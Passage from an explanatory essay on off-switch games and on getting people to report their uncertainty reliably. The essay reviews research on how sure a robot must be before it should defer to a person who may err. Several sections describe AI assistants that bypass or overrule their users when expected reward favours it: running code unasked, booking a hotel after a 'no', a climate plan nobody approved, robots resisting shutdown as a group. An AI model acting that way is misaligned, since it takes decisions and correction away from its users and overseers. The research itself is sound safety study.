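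$$P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{wrong veto}) \times \text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad}) \times P(\text{right veto}) \times \text{loss}$$

For the box, the left side is 2.375 and the right side is 2.25. Separating the owner's two kinds of error is useful because unsure people often play safe. Suppose she says "keep it" whenever she is in doubt, so that she saves 95 percent of valuable boxes but also keeps 45 percent of the rubbish. The left side rises to 4.275 and the right side to only 2.85, so her caution gives the confident robot more reason to overrule her. For a robot that was 80 percent sure, the same caution would raise the value of deferring to her from 3 points to 3.8.

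### Learning her preferences before deciding

Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive, and that the robot in that version never learns her preferences. They model the problem as a signalling game, in which a person who knows something sends a message to a robot that doesn't. Their example is a cook who wants a very good risotto:

1. She sends the robot a list of choices, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 to 5.
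2. The robot fits a Gaussian process to them. This is a probability distribution over the curves that could describe her taste, and it narrows as she adds choices.
3. The robot compares a new recipe with the best one she knows. It can make the new one, do nothing or defer to her.
4. If it defers, she either lets it make the new recipe or switches it off.

Their first model of human error adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to how good each option seems to her. If two recipes are equally good, she picks either with equal probability, and if one is far better, she almost always picks it. Let $m$ be the robot's estimate of how much better the new recipe is, and $v$ the variance of that estimate. Their result, rearranged, gives the gain from deferring over the robot's own best choice:

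$$\Delta = \frac{v}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The first term is the robot's gain from her knowledge of her own taste, and the second is its loss when she overrules a good guess. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, a robot whose estimate has a variance of 1 loses 0.09 by deferring, so it makes the recipe. At a variance of 4 it gains 0.26, so it asks her.

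This leads to four cases:

| | The robot knows her utility exactly | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the formula |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to someone who errs, but it isn't enough.

In the second model, the cook can't tell two recipes apart when they differ by less than a limit $\sigma$, and she answers by choosing both. The game therefore has a third possible message, "I can't decide", besides the two firm answers. It is in her interest to send it when it is true, because the robot is trying to get her what she wants.

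When she can't choose between the recipes, Benavoli and colleagues give deferring two possible payoffs, one for each recipe, and subtract a penalty $\varepsilon$ from both because her answer is imprecise. Suppose the robot knows that the new recipe is worth 5.5 and the old one 5, and she can't taste a difference smaller than 1. Deferring is worth either $5.5 - \varepsilon$ or $5 - \varepsilon$. Both are below 5.5, so the robot makes the new recipe without asking. If the robot is uncertain about the recipes' values, whether it defers depends on how it compares the two payoffs of deferring with the single payoff of the best alternative. A strict criterion requires both payoffs to be at least as high as that alternative's, while a lenient one requires only the higher payoff to be.

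Without the penalty, the lenient criterion would allow the robot to defer in the example. A penalty makes sense for the jam jars, since the owner is indifferent and asking wastes her time. It is harder to justify for her late father's suits, because her difficulty in choosing is not just a lack of precision, and she may care a lot about who decides.

Benavoli and colleagues separately treat problems like the suits example, which involve several utility functions at once. A robot that knows all of these functions exactly should still never defer to a person who errs. In many other cases, the options are incomparable for the robot too, and the theory doesn't determine what it should do. The researchers expect robots to defer more often in these problems because several utility functions are harder to learn than one, but they haven't tested this.

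Penalising a robot for each message weakens deference further. A robot that knows the person's utility exactly will then never defer, even if she is perfectly rational, because it would lose points for an answer it already has. An uncertain robot defers only if the gain exceeds the penalty. In the garage, if the owner is right 80 percent of the time, deferring is worth 7 points and acting alone is worth 6.5. A 1-point penalty for bothering her reduces the value of deferring to 6, so the robot throws the box out. A small penalty is a reasonable way to stop a robot from pestering her, but it also gives the robot a reason to overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages.

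They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy choices from it and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. One method kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the other three kept some measure of uncertainty. The robot never deferred when it used the single estimate. The other three methods led to similar decisions, although they differed in how accurately they computed the uncertainty. The theory already implies that a robot with a single estimate never defers, so the simulations illustrate that result more than they test it. The similarity among the other three is more informative because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty is often good enough.

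Benavoli and colleagues count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but the two are different for a robot working in a garage. The robot can throw out a chair without asking its owner and still stop when the owner shouts.

### When the robot knows things she doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

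In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

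| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her approval. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Since refusing scores 0, the average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 point.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code earns 3 or −1 points, an average of 1. With modern code, she refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does better. When she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy, the assistant earns 3 points by running code that she would have refused, even though refusing would have been rational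 given what she knew.

Part of the benefit comes from what she learns by being asked. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer that the code is modern. An assistant that could tell her which code it had would do even better, averaging 2, because she would make the right choice every time. It could then always wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this result, that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. So the robot in the garage should tell the owner about the newspapers before it asks about the box.

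Telling the user only a little more can make an assistant defer to her less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always waits for her decision almost never does so once a single extra message is allowed. Letting the user see more can have a similar effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she decides less often.

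It is an open question how often such cases occur outside constructed examples. The model also assumes a single round, a single assistant and no penalty for getting an answer. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that robots that would each allow a shutdown individually can resist it as a group.

The assistant that bypasses the user gets her a better average result, at least by the model's score. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because the score may leave out some things she cares about. For instance, she might object to an assistant that runs code on her computer without asking.

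### Confidence that nobody has checked

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that expected reward is too weak a basis for deference. In his example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for a traveller. It estimates the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is therefore worth 40 on average, and deferring to a traveller who never errs is worth 40.5.

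Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the assistant should stop deferring once errors exceed about 1.2 percent. At 2 percent, deferring is worth 39.7. Listening to her and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. If she said no, it would be 84 percent sure she didn't want the hotel, but it would still book because a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes loses only 5.

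People who say "I'm not sure" surely err more than 2 percent of the time, though that rate may seem high for a simple yes or no. Neth argues that the exact rate doesn't matter much, because for any rate above zero, the assistant should stop deferring once it is confident enough.

A more serious objection is that the assistant is behaving correctly. If it has good reason to believe that she would like the hotel and that her "no" was a slip, it should make the booking. Neth accepts this for an assistant whose starting beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty and deference because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right starting beliefs are presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.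 If the machine is confident enough that people won't mind, it goes ahead without asking.

A machine may also fail to value her answer. As the previous section explained, free information is sure to help only an agent that is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will only approximate it. Strong guarantees therefore rest on assumptions that the machines people build may not meet, and relaxing those assumptions to cover more machines leaves little guaranteed.

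A robot's initial beliefs can lead it to act wrongly even when the person makes no mistakes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible target needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, so she places a block there. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were working alone reasons that she would always place it there if she wanted that target, and half the time if she wanted the other. If it started with a 20 percent belief in her actual target, its belief rises to only 33 percent. The other target still seems more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If she had placed hers on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side. Whenever its initial belief in her target is below one third, she can't get the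 shape she wants.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that she chose her move with its reaction in mind. If she wanted a block on top, she would have put it there herself to avoid confusion, so if she puts a block at the side, she must want both there. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the right target whatever it believed before, and she loses nothing by signalling.

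This lets a person with a clear goal correct an overconfident robot without the robot having to start out less confident. It could work badly for someone who hasn't decided on a goal. If she puts a block at the side without much thought, the robot interprets that as a deliberate message and becomes certain of a goal she never had.

### Deference as a fixed rule

The alternative is to make the robot always defer, even when it expects to do better by acting alone. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure the box is rubbish, and the owner is right 75 percent of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, obeying her scores 0.125 points less per box, on average, than acting alone. But if only 80 percent of the boxes it feels this sure about are rubbish, acting alone loses an average of 4 points per box while obeying her gains 3, a 7-point advantage for deferring. A designer who sees even a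 2 percent chance of such overconfidence should therefore make the robot always defer.

A robot that allowed for the same chance would be slightly less than 95 percent sure and would defer on its own. But an overconfident robot is unlikely to allow for it.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), builds such a rule into the robot's objective. The robot adds up five scores, in order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ satisfy

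$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

where $B$ is the most that the task can gain or lose. No task reward can then make up for failing to wait. This holds for any human error rate and however the robot and the human divide the relevant knowledge, so the puzzles that Garber and colleagues found don't arise. If the robot learns the scores imperfectly, the possible chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a similar approach and ranks obedience to a shutdown command above any amount of task reward. The robot must never block a shutdown the human wants, nor cause one she doesn't want.

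An agent can also be trained to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and learns from rewards when asking is worthwhile. The agent does not have to be uncertain about what the human wants. Training is more flexible than a fixed ranking, but the agent's deference is only as dependable as the rewards used to train it.

A system that defers to people without accounting for human error will sometimes carry out their mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, who found that a robot can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal orders. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, so a perfectly obedient robot can still do harm on average.

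To rule that out, Nayebi adds two conditions. Switching the robot off must not be harmful on average, and the human must be vigilant, meaning that she stops the robot whenever the action looks worse than doing nothing, given what she knows. An unsure owner can be vigilant without knowing what is in the box, as long as she understands that "probably rubbish" isn't good enough when a mistake loses six times as many points as a success gains. If she is 60 percent sure it's rubbish and tells the robot to throw it out, she isn't vigilant, because by her own estimate that loses 18 points on average.

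A robot can avoid some of these losses by always obeying her "no" but treating her "yes" as permission, acting only if its own estimate also favours acting. By that estimate, this can't do worse than full obedience, because the robot gives up only actions that it expects to do harm. For example, the robot that lost 2 points by obeying an owner who was only guessing would keep the box and lose nothing. The rule doesn't help when the robot is overconfident and she wrongly agrees with it, or when she wrongly says no.

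Most of these games don't include "I'm not sure" as a reply, so a fixed rule has to specify how the robot should treat it. Counting it as a "no" works well when doing nothing is safe, as when a box can stay in the garage for another week. It works less well for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous.

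## Getting people to report their uncertainty reliably

A rule for handling "I'm not sure" helps only if the owner says so when they are unsure. People usually guess if they have no way to express doubt, and they may claim to be unsure when it is convenient. How often either happens depends a good deal on how the system asks.

### Offering "don't know" as an answer

Survey organisations typically leave "don't know" off the list of answers to opinion questions. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* traces this practice largely to a 2002 study by Krosnick and colleagues, who analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They concluded that the option encourages satisficing, or thinking just enough to get past a question. Surveys that offered it got fewer usable answers, and the quality of those answers was no higher.

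Other researchers, including Smith in 1985, had the opposite worry, that people without an opinion make one up if the list of answers doesn't include "no opinion". If that option only saves people effort, the balance of opinion among those who still answer should stay the same, but if it removes guesses, which split roughly evenly between two answers, the balance should move away from 50–50.

*Estimating public opinion from surveys* tested the effect of offering a "don't know" option online, with 4,810 people in the United States and eight questions about policy. Everyone could skip any question, but only half of them saw "don't know" below "support" and "oppose". People who saw the option chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15 percent of the time, while those who didn't see it skipped 10 times out of 19,240. Letting people skip a question is therefore a poor substitute for offering "don't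 know" as an answer.

Offering a "don't know" option moved the balance of opinion among all respondents by only 1 percentage point on average, which may be chance. The shift was much larger among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, they split almost evenly when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39 percent of those who still answered wanted to keep the tax. The best-informed people also used the option, but their balance of opinion on this question hardly moved. So each account seems to be right about a different group. The option removes guesses by people who know little and saves effort for those who know more. Three of the eight questions didn't fit this pattern.

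People who chose an answer also felt surer of it when "don't know" was available, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This is probably because the least confident people chose "don't know", as a robot's designer would want, and not because the option made anyone more confident.

In the garage, the robot should therefore offer "I don't know" as an answer when it asks about a box the owner packed years ago, but it can leave that option out when it asks whether she wants the door shut.

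Some people also use "don't know" to hide an opinion. Berinsky found in 2004 that it lets respondents avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration. The owner might likewise say she isn't sure about an ugly vase because the sister who gave it to her is standing next to her. People have less to hide on factual questions, and Luskin and Bullock found in 2011 that "don't know" mostly reflected a lack of knowledge there.

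### What a single "not sure" leaves out

A robot can choose its next step more reliably if its owner can report why she is unsure, instead of just pressing a "not sure" button. Suppose that half of her "not sure" replies mean she lacks a fact, 30 percent mean she likes both options equally and 20 percent mean she is torn. With only one button, the robot can't distinguish these cases, so its best policy is to find the missing fact, which suits her half the time. If it offers three buttons, one for each reason, and she picks the right one nine times out of ten, its next step suits her 90 percent of the time.

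It is a guess that people can sort their own doubts this well, and the wording will matter. "I can't tell" would be a bad label, because it could mean that she sees no difference between the options, that she sees a big difference but can't settle it, or that she can't see into the box. It is probably safer to name the next step:

- "Either is fine, you pick" for the jam jars.
- "Leave it, I'll decide" for her father's suits.
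- "Show me more first" for the box she has forgotten.

Some wrong answers do more harm than others. If she mistakenly picks "leave it" for the jars, they stay on the shelf for another month, but if she mistakenly picks "either is fine" for the suits, she may lose them. The robot could reasonably ask her to confirm "you pick" before doing anything irreversible, and accept the other two answers without further questions.

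### Rewarding honest confidence

If somebody can check an answer later, the system can also reward people for being honest about their uncertainty. A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The best-known one, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, uses squared error.

Say the owner believes with probability $p$ that the box holds old magazines, and reports a probability $r$. She loses $(1-r)^2$ points if it does hold magazines and $r^2$ if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

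$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

She can't change the first part of the right-hand side, and the second part is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes. The table compares her expected loss when she is 60 percent sure under two rules, squared error and one that penalises the absolute difference between her report and the truth.

| She reports | Loss under squared error | Loss under plain distance |
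|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a person is 60 percent sure but reports 90 percent, her expected loss under squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Scoring her by the plain distance between her report and the outcome, which looks just as reasonable, rewards her for claiming to be certain. A designer who picks a scoring rule by intuition can therefore easily train people to overstate their confidence.

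Even the proper scoring rule penalizes small errors only slightly. Reporting 50 percent instead of 60 lowers her expected score by only 0.01, so she has little reason to think hard about which is right.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to find out the truth. A robot can open the box to check for magazines, but it can't check whether she would really rather keep the suits. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, avoids this problem by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. It needs many respondents, so it doesn't work with one owner.

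### Double or nothing

Companies that build AI systems often pay crowd workers small sums to label images or transcribe speech. They usually pay per completed task, so workers answer questions they aren't sure of. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment scheme that makes it worthwhile to choose "I'm not sure" instead.

The employer mixes in a few check questions whose answers it already knows, and workers don't know which ones they are. The employer also picks a confidence threshold $T$, below which it would rather the worker skip the question. The bonus depends only on the check questions. Each right answer multiplies it by $1/T$, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. With three check questions and a threshold of one half, a bonus that starts at 10 cents doubles with each right answer and reaches 80 cents if all three are right.

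A worker who is right with probability $p$ expects an answer to multiply the bonus by $p/T$, where $T$ is the threshold. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus when $p$ is above $T$ and lowers it when $p$ is below. For yes/no questions, the threshold has to be higher than one half, because nobody is less than 50 percent sure of their preferred answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, someone who is 60 percent sure expects to multiply the bonus by 0.8 and should skip. Someone who is 90 percent sure expects to multiply it by 1.2 and should answer.

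Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, and it is natural to look for a milder version. Shah and Zhou prove that there isn't one if the employer accepts a modest condition, which they call "no free lunch": a worker who gets every attempted check question wrong must receive the minimum. Their argument starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly $T$. For this worker, answering and skipping must be worth the same, whatever happens on the other questions:

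$$T\,f(\text{right}) + (1-T)\,f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

Here $f$ is the bonus. Suppose the worker gets one check question wrong and skips the others. The condition sets the bonus to 0. If the worker instead answers one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is 0, and since a bonus can't be negative, it must be 0 whether the new answer is right or wrong. The same argument applies to the other skipped questions in turn, so a single mistake always removes the whole bonus. With $f(\text{wrong})$ equal to 0, the equation makes a right answer worth $1/T$ times as much as a skip, which is the double-or-nothing rule.

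An employer who drops the condition can add up rewards instead of multiplying them, for instance by paying a third of the 80 cents for each right answer and a sixth for each skip. People still earn the most on average by being honest, but someone who answers yes/no questions at random earns an average of 40 cents, as does someone who skips everything, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

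Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, with nine tasks and 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers under the scheme made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers under ordinary pay. To allow for the missing answers, the researchers also combined the votes of 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. The final labels had fewer errors in most cases, often less than half as many. The cost was about the same or lower. In a version with several confidence levels, workers were right more often when they reported higher confidence.

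The experiments don't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the option to skip. Workers under ordinary pay had no "I'm not sure" button, so the button alone may explain much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou doubt that people fully understood the scheme after a few minutes, and don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference. They think the incentive matters mainly in the long run, once workers have had time to find ways to game a payment.

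The scheme also relies on workers to judge accurately how likely they are to be right. If they are supposed to answer only when they are at least 75 percent sure, someone who feels 80 percent sure but is right only 60 percent of the time will honestly choose to answer. Payment can remove a reason to lie about confidence, but it doesn't make that confidence more accurate.

### Asking for a number

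If a system needs more detail than "answer" or "skip" provides, it can ask people for probabilities. Suppose 51 people look at a blurry photo and each is 51 percent sure it shows a frog. If they have to name one animal, all 51 say "frog", and the result looks like certainty.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to give photos soft labels, which spread the probability over several answers. The photos came from a standard collection with ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any categories that the photo definitely didn't show. Image classifiers trained on soft labels from about six people per photo did about as well as classifiers trained on single answers from 51 people per photo.

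But a soft label took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single answer. Six people therefore spent a total of 192 seconds on each photo, while the 51 people spent about 92. Soft labels require fewer people, which matters if those people are radiologists, but they take more time overall.

Knowing which two categories a person finds most likely may be more useful than knowing the probabilities they assign. In one comparison, Collins and colleagues ignored the probabilities and split each label equally between the person's two most likely categories. Most results got slightly worse, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error. They estimate that six people could name two categories each in 77 seconds. They still see a benefit in asking for probabilities, but asking only for the two categories seems to get most of it. A robot could likewise ask the owner for her two best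 guesses about what is in the box. If she says "magazines or letters", it has much more reason to open the box than if she says "magazines or newspapers".

### What "probably" means

Most people would rather say "probably" than "70 percent", so the system has to decide what probability the word stands for. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in models that identify birds. These models first estimate features that people can understand, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then use them to predict the species. A person can correct a wrong feature, and the model predicts again. Designers usually assume that the person making the correction is certain and right.

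In a widely used set of bird photos, people had labeled their descriptions of features "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Researchers tried converting "probably" into different probabilities, and the choice sometimes dramatically affected how well the model identified birds. It's also unclear from the word which possibilities the person has in mind. Somebody who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be sure it isn't round. When the researchers spread the doubt over all the possible shapes, the person's corrections became much less useful.

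The trouble arose partly because the models had been trained only on labels that were certain. In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, such models performed poorly when a person's corrections were uncertain. Training them on uncertain labels made them more robust, but too much uncertainty in those labels hurt their performance.

The team then asked 89 people to each describe 28 features of two birds by dragging bars to show how likely each possibility was. The resulting 4,984 detailed labels made it possible to measure calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, the things she calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true 70 percent of the time.

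Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were far off. On average, they put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The most common values were 0 and 100, perhaps because people saved effort by ignoring unlikely possibilities and rounding up likely ones. These measurements are rough. They overstate how well calibrated people were by counting many easy zeros, since hardly any birds are purple. They can also penalize reasonable uncertainty, because the "correct" features were averages for the species, and a person who could not see a bird's wing had good reason to be unsure of its shape.

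More detail didn't always help the models either. Some human corrections turned a wrong prediction into a right one, but others did the reverse.

### Learning what one person's words are worth

The system can interpret "probably" differently for each person, based on how often that person is right when they say it. The arithmetic is simple, and Collins and colleagues suggest, as future work, doing this from a small number of answers per person.

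Suppose people in general are right 75 percent of the time when they say "probably". The robot could start with that figure and give it the weight of eight answers, six of them right. It then opens ten boxes about which the owner said "probably" and finds that she was right about five. That makes 11 right out of 18, so her "probably" now counts as 61 percent. If her brother was right about all ten of his boxes, his total is 16 out of 18, and his "probably" counts as 89 percent. Throwing out a box requires 86 percent, so the robot could act on his word but not on hers.

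With a record like this, words can work as well as numbers, as long as the person uses them consistently. Shah and Zhou chose a few verbal levels over exact probabilities, citing psychological research that finds people more comfortable and consistent with coarse answers.

The record is only useful for similar questions. The owner may be very good at recognising her own tools but very bad at remembering what she packed ten years ago, so the robot shouldn't use one record for both. If the robot throws some boxes out unopened, it never learns whether she was right about them. If it opens only the boxes it has doubts about, her record will look worse than it should, because those are probably the hard ones. Opening a few boxes at random, including some she is sure about, would make the record fairer.

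### How long an answer takes

People also reveal something about their confidence without being asked, for example by answering slowly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to help learn people's preferences from a series of choices between two options.

The method relies on a model from psychology called a diffusion model. It describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence favours one of them by a fixed amount $a$. If one option is better for her by $u$, the evidence drifts towards it at speed $u$, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The chance that she chooses the better option, and the average time she takes to decide, are

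$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as $au$ grows. When the options are equally good, the average time is $a^2$. The table sets $a$ to 1, so the times are relative to the time for an exact tie.

| How much better ($u$) | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
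| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A weak preference slows choices because noise keeps undoing the drift's progress. The table also shows that decision time is most useful when the person already chooses the better option nearly every time. When $u$ rises from 2 to 4, her choices hardly change, but her decision time halves.

Customers of an online shop skip almost everything it recommends, so the skips alone don't show how much they dislike each product. But a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals $u/a$. If a customer always skips two products, but takes half a second on average for one and two seconds for the other, the formula gives a dislike four times as strong for the first. The system can then combine many such estimates by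 assuming that a product's value is a weighted sum of its features.

In simulations based on three sets of real choices and response times, this method found a person's favourite option more reliably than methods that used choices alone, within the same total answering time. The simulated answers came from the diffusion model, fitted to each real participant, so the result shows how much response times help if people behave like the model, which they may not.

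Response time is less useful as a signal of uncertainty than this success suggests. It helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak, so it is good for ranking things a person clearly wants or doesn't want, but not for working out which way a hesitant person leans. A single slow answer is also weak evidence of hesitation. In the model, decision times for two equally good options have a standard deviation of about 80 percent of their average, so many ties produce fast answers, and fairly clear preferences sometimes produce slow ones.

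Slowness has other causes too. People differ in the amount of evidence $a$ they need before answering, so a careful person takes longer than an impulsive one even when both have the same preference. The robot should compare the owner's response time with her own usual speed rather than her brother's, and allow for the time she needs to take in the question. She may also answer slowly because she is distracted, and that delay isn't evidence about her preference. The researchers warn that crowd workers' attention may wander, and suggest tracking their eyes to filter out unreliable times.

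The model also concerns preferences, and not knowing a fact can be quite different. Someone who has no idea what is in the box can say so as soon as they are asked.

### Hedges, pauses and tone

Speech offers more clues than timing, and less confident people tend to hedge and hesitate more. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman tested whether a machine could make good use of these clues, using ITSPOKE, a computer tutor that teaches physics to beginners in spoken conversation.

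Most computer tutors respond only to whether an answer is right. LearnLab's *Student Uncertainty* describes experiments based on the idea that a right answer can also hide a gap in understanding if the student is unsure of it. To find out whether responding to such answers helps, the researchers first removed the need for the computer to detect uncertainty. *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) describes a study in which a hidden person listened to each answer, recognised the words and marked whether the student sounded uncertain. The computer then chose its reply.

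Eighty-one students had 405 conversations with the tutor. Two versions of it, called basic and empirical, responded to uncertainty. The other two were controls, one that ignored uncertainty and one that adapted its replies at random. The random version made it possible to tell whether any improvement came from the timing of the adapted replies or from the replies themselves.

Forbes-Riley and Litman (2009), in *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus*, found that responding to students' uncertainty improved learning, but only with one of the two methods and only for women. Students with less expertise learned most from one of the adaptive tutors but preferred the other. Students with more expertise learned more from one of them and preferred neither. With about 20 students per version, these differences between groups could easily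 be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to judge a system's response to uncertainty by how much people like it.

A real tutor has to detect uncertainty by itself. In a separate paper, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) replaced the hidden listener with software that detected uncertainty. When they analysed the system's errors, they found problems both in recognising a student's doubt during the conversation and in responding to it.

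A tutor that misjudges whether a student is unsure either wastes a minute on an unneeded explanation or leaves the student slightly confused. In the garage, missing the owner's doubt can lose the owner 60 points. A robot should therefore take even faint signs of doubt seriously before it throws something away, but it can mostly ignore them when it is moving a chair.

Hedges mislead most when people use them to be polite. A guest who says "I think that might be my coat" knows the coat is theirs. If the owner's brother says "I'm not sure you want to throw that out", he means no. A system that only counts hedging words would mistake his clear objection for a weak opinion, so it also has to consider what he is hedging about. Pauses and tone are unreliable signs of doubt too, since a tired person can sound hesitant about everything. When the stakes are high, the system can ask, "Do you mean I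 should keep it?"

### When "yes" is the quickest way out

The opposite mistake is to trust a confident answer from someone who only wants the questions to stop. Suppose the robot accepts "yes" immediately but follows every "I'm not sure" with three more questions. The owner is 80 percent sure the box is rubbish and can't remember more. If she says "yes", the robot throws the box out, and she loses 4 points on average. If she admits her doubt, the robot keeps the box, but she loses 2 points to annoyance with each follow-up question, or 6 in total. She does better to sound certain, even though she knows the box isn't safe to throw out.

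If the robot asked a single follow-up question, she would lose only 2 points by being honest and would have no reason to pretend. The robot could also say "I'll have a look" and open the box without asking her anything else. But if saying "not sure" takes no effort, she may say it about things she could have worked out in a few seconds. As a rough guide, "I'm not sure" should take her about as much effort as "yes".

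The robot should also remember how it got an answer. An immediate "yes" from her is better evidence than one that follows two rounds of "I'm not sure", unless she has looked in the box in the meantime.

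## Learning from comparisons the person cannot decide

Few people can put a number on how much they value a result, but most can pick the better of two. Many systems therefore learn from preference comparisons, in which a person chooses between two behaviours or two written answers. The system then fits a reward function that makes the person's choices as probable as possible. Sometimes the person can't choose, so the system also needs a way to handle those pairs.

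Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked contractors to compare two clips at a time of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. One network learned to predict their choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward, while another learned to behave in ways that earned that reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written reward function.

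Their prediction formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the usual response model with two options and $\beta = 1$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_A - r_B$$

The formula predicts choices using only the gap $d$ between the two rewards, and fitting estimates that gap from observed choices. If people choose A over B 73 times in 100, the system infers a gap of about 1.

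### A threshold for "about equal"

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add a third answer, "about equal", and a number $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. One way to understand their model is to imagine that the person senses the gap plus some random noise. They choose A if the result is above $\delta$, B if it is below $-\delta$, and "about equal" if it is in between. The probabilities are then

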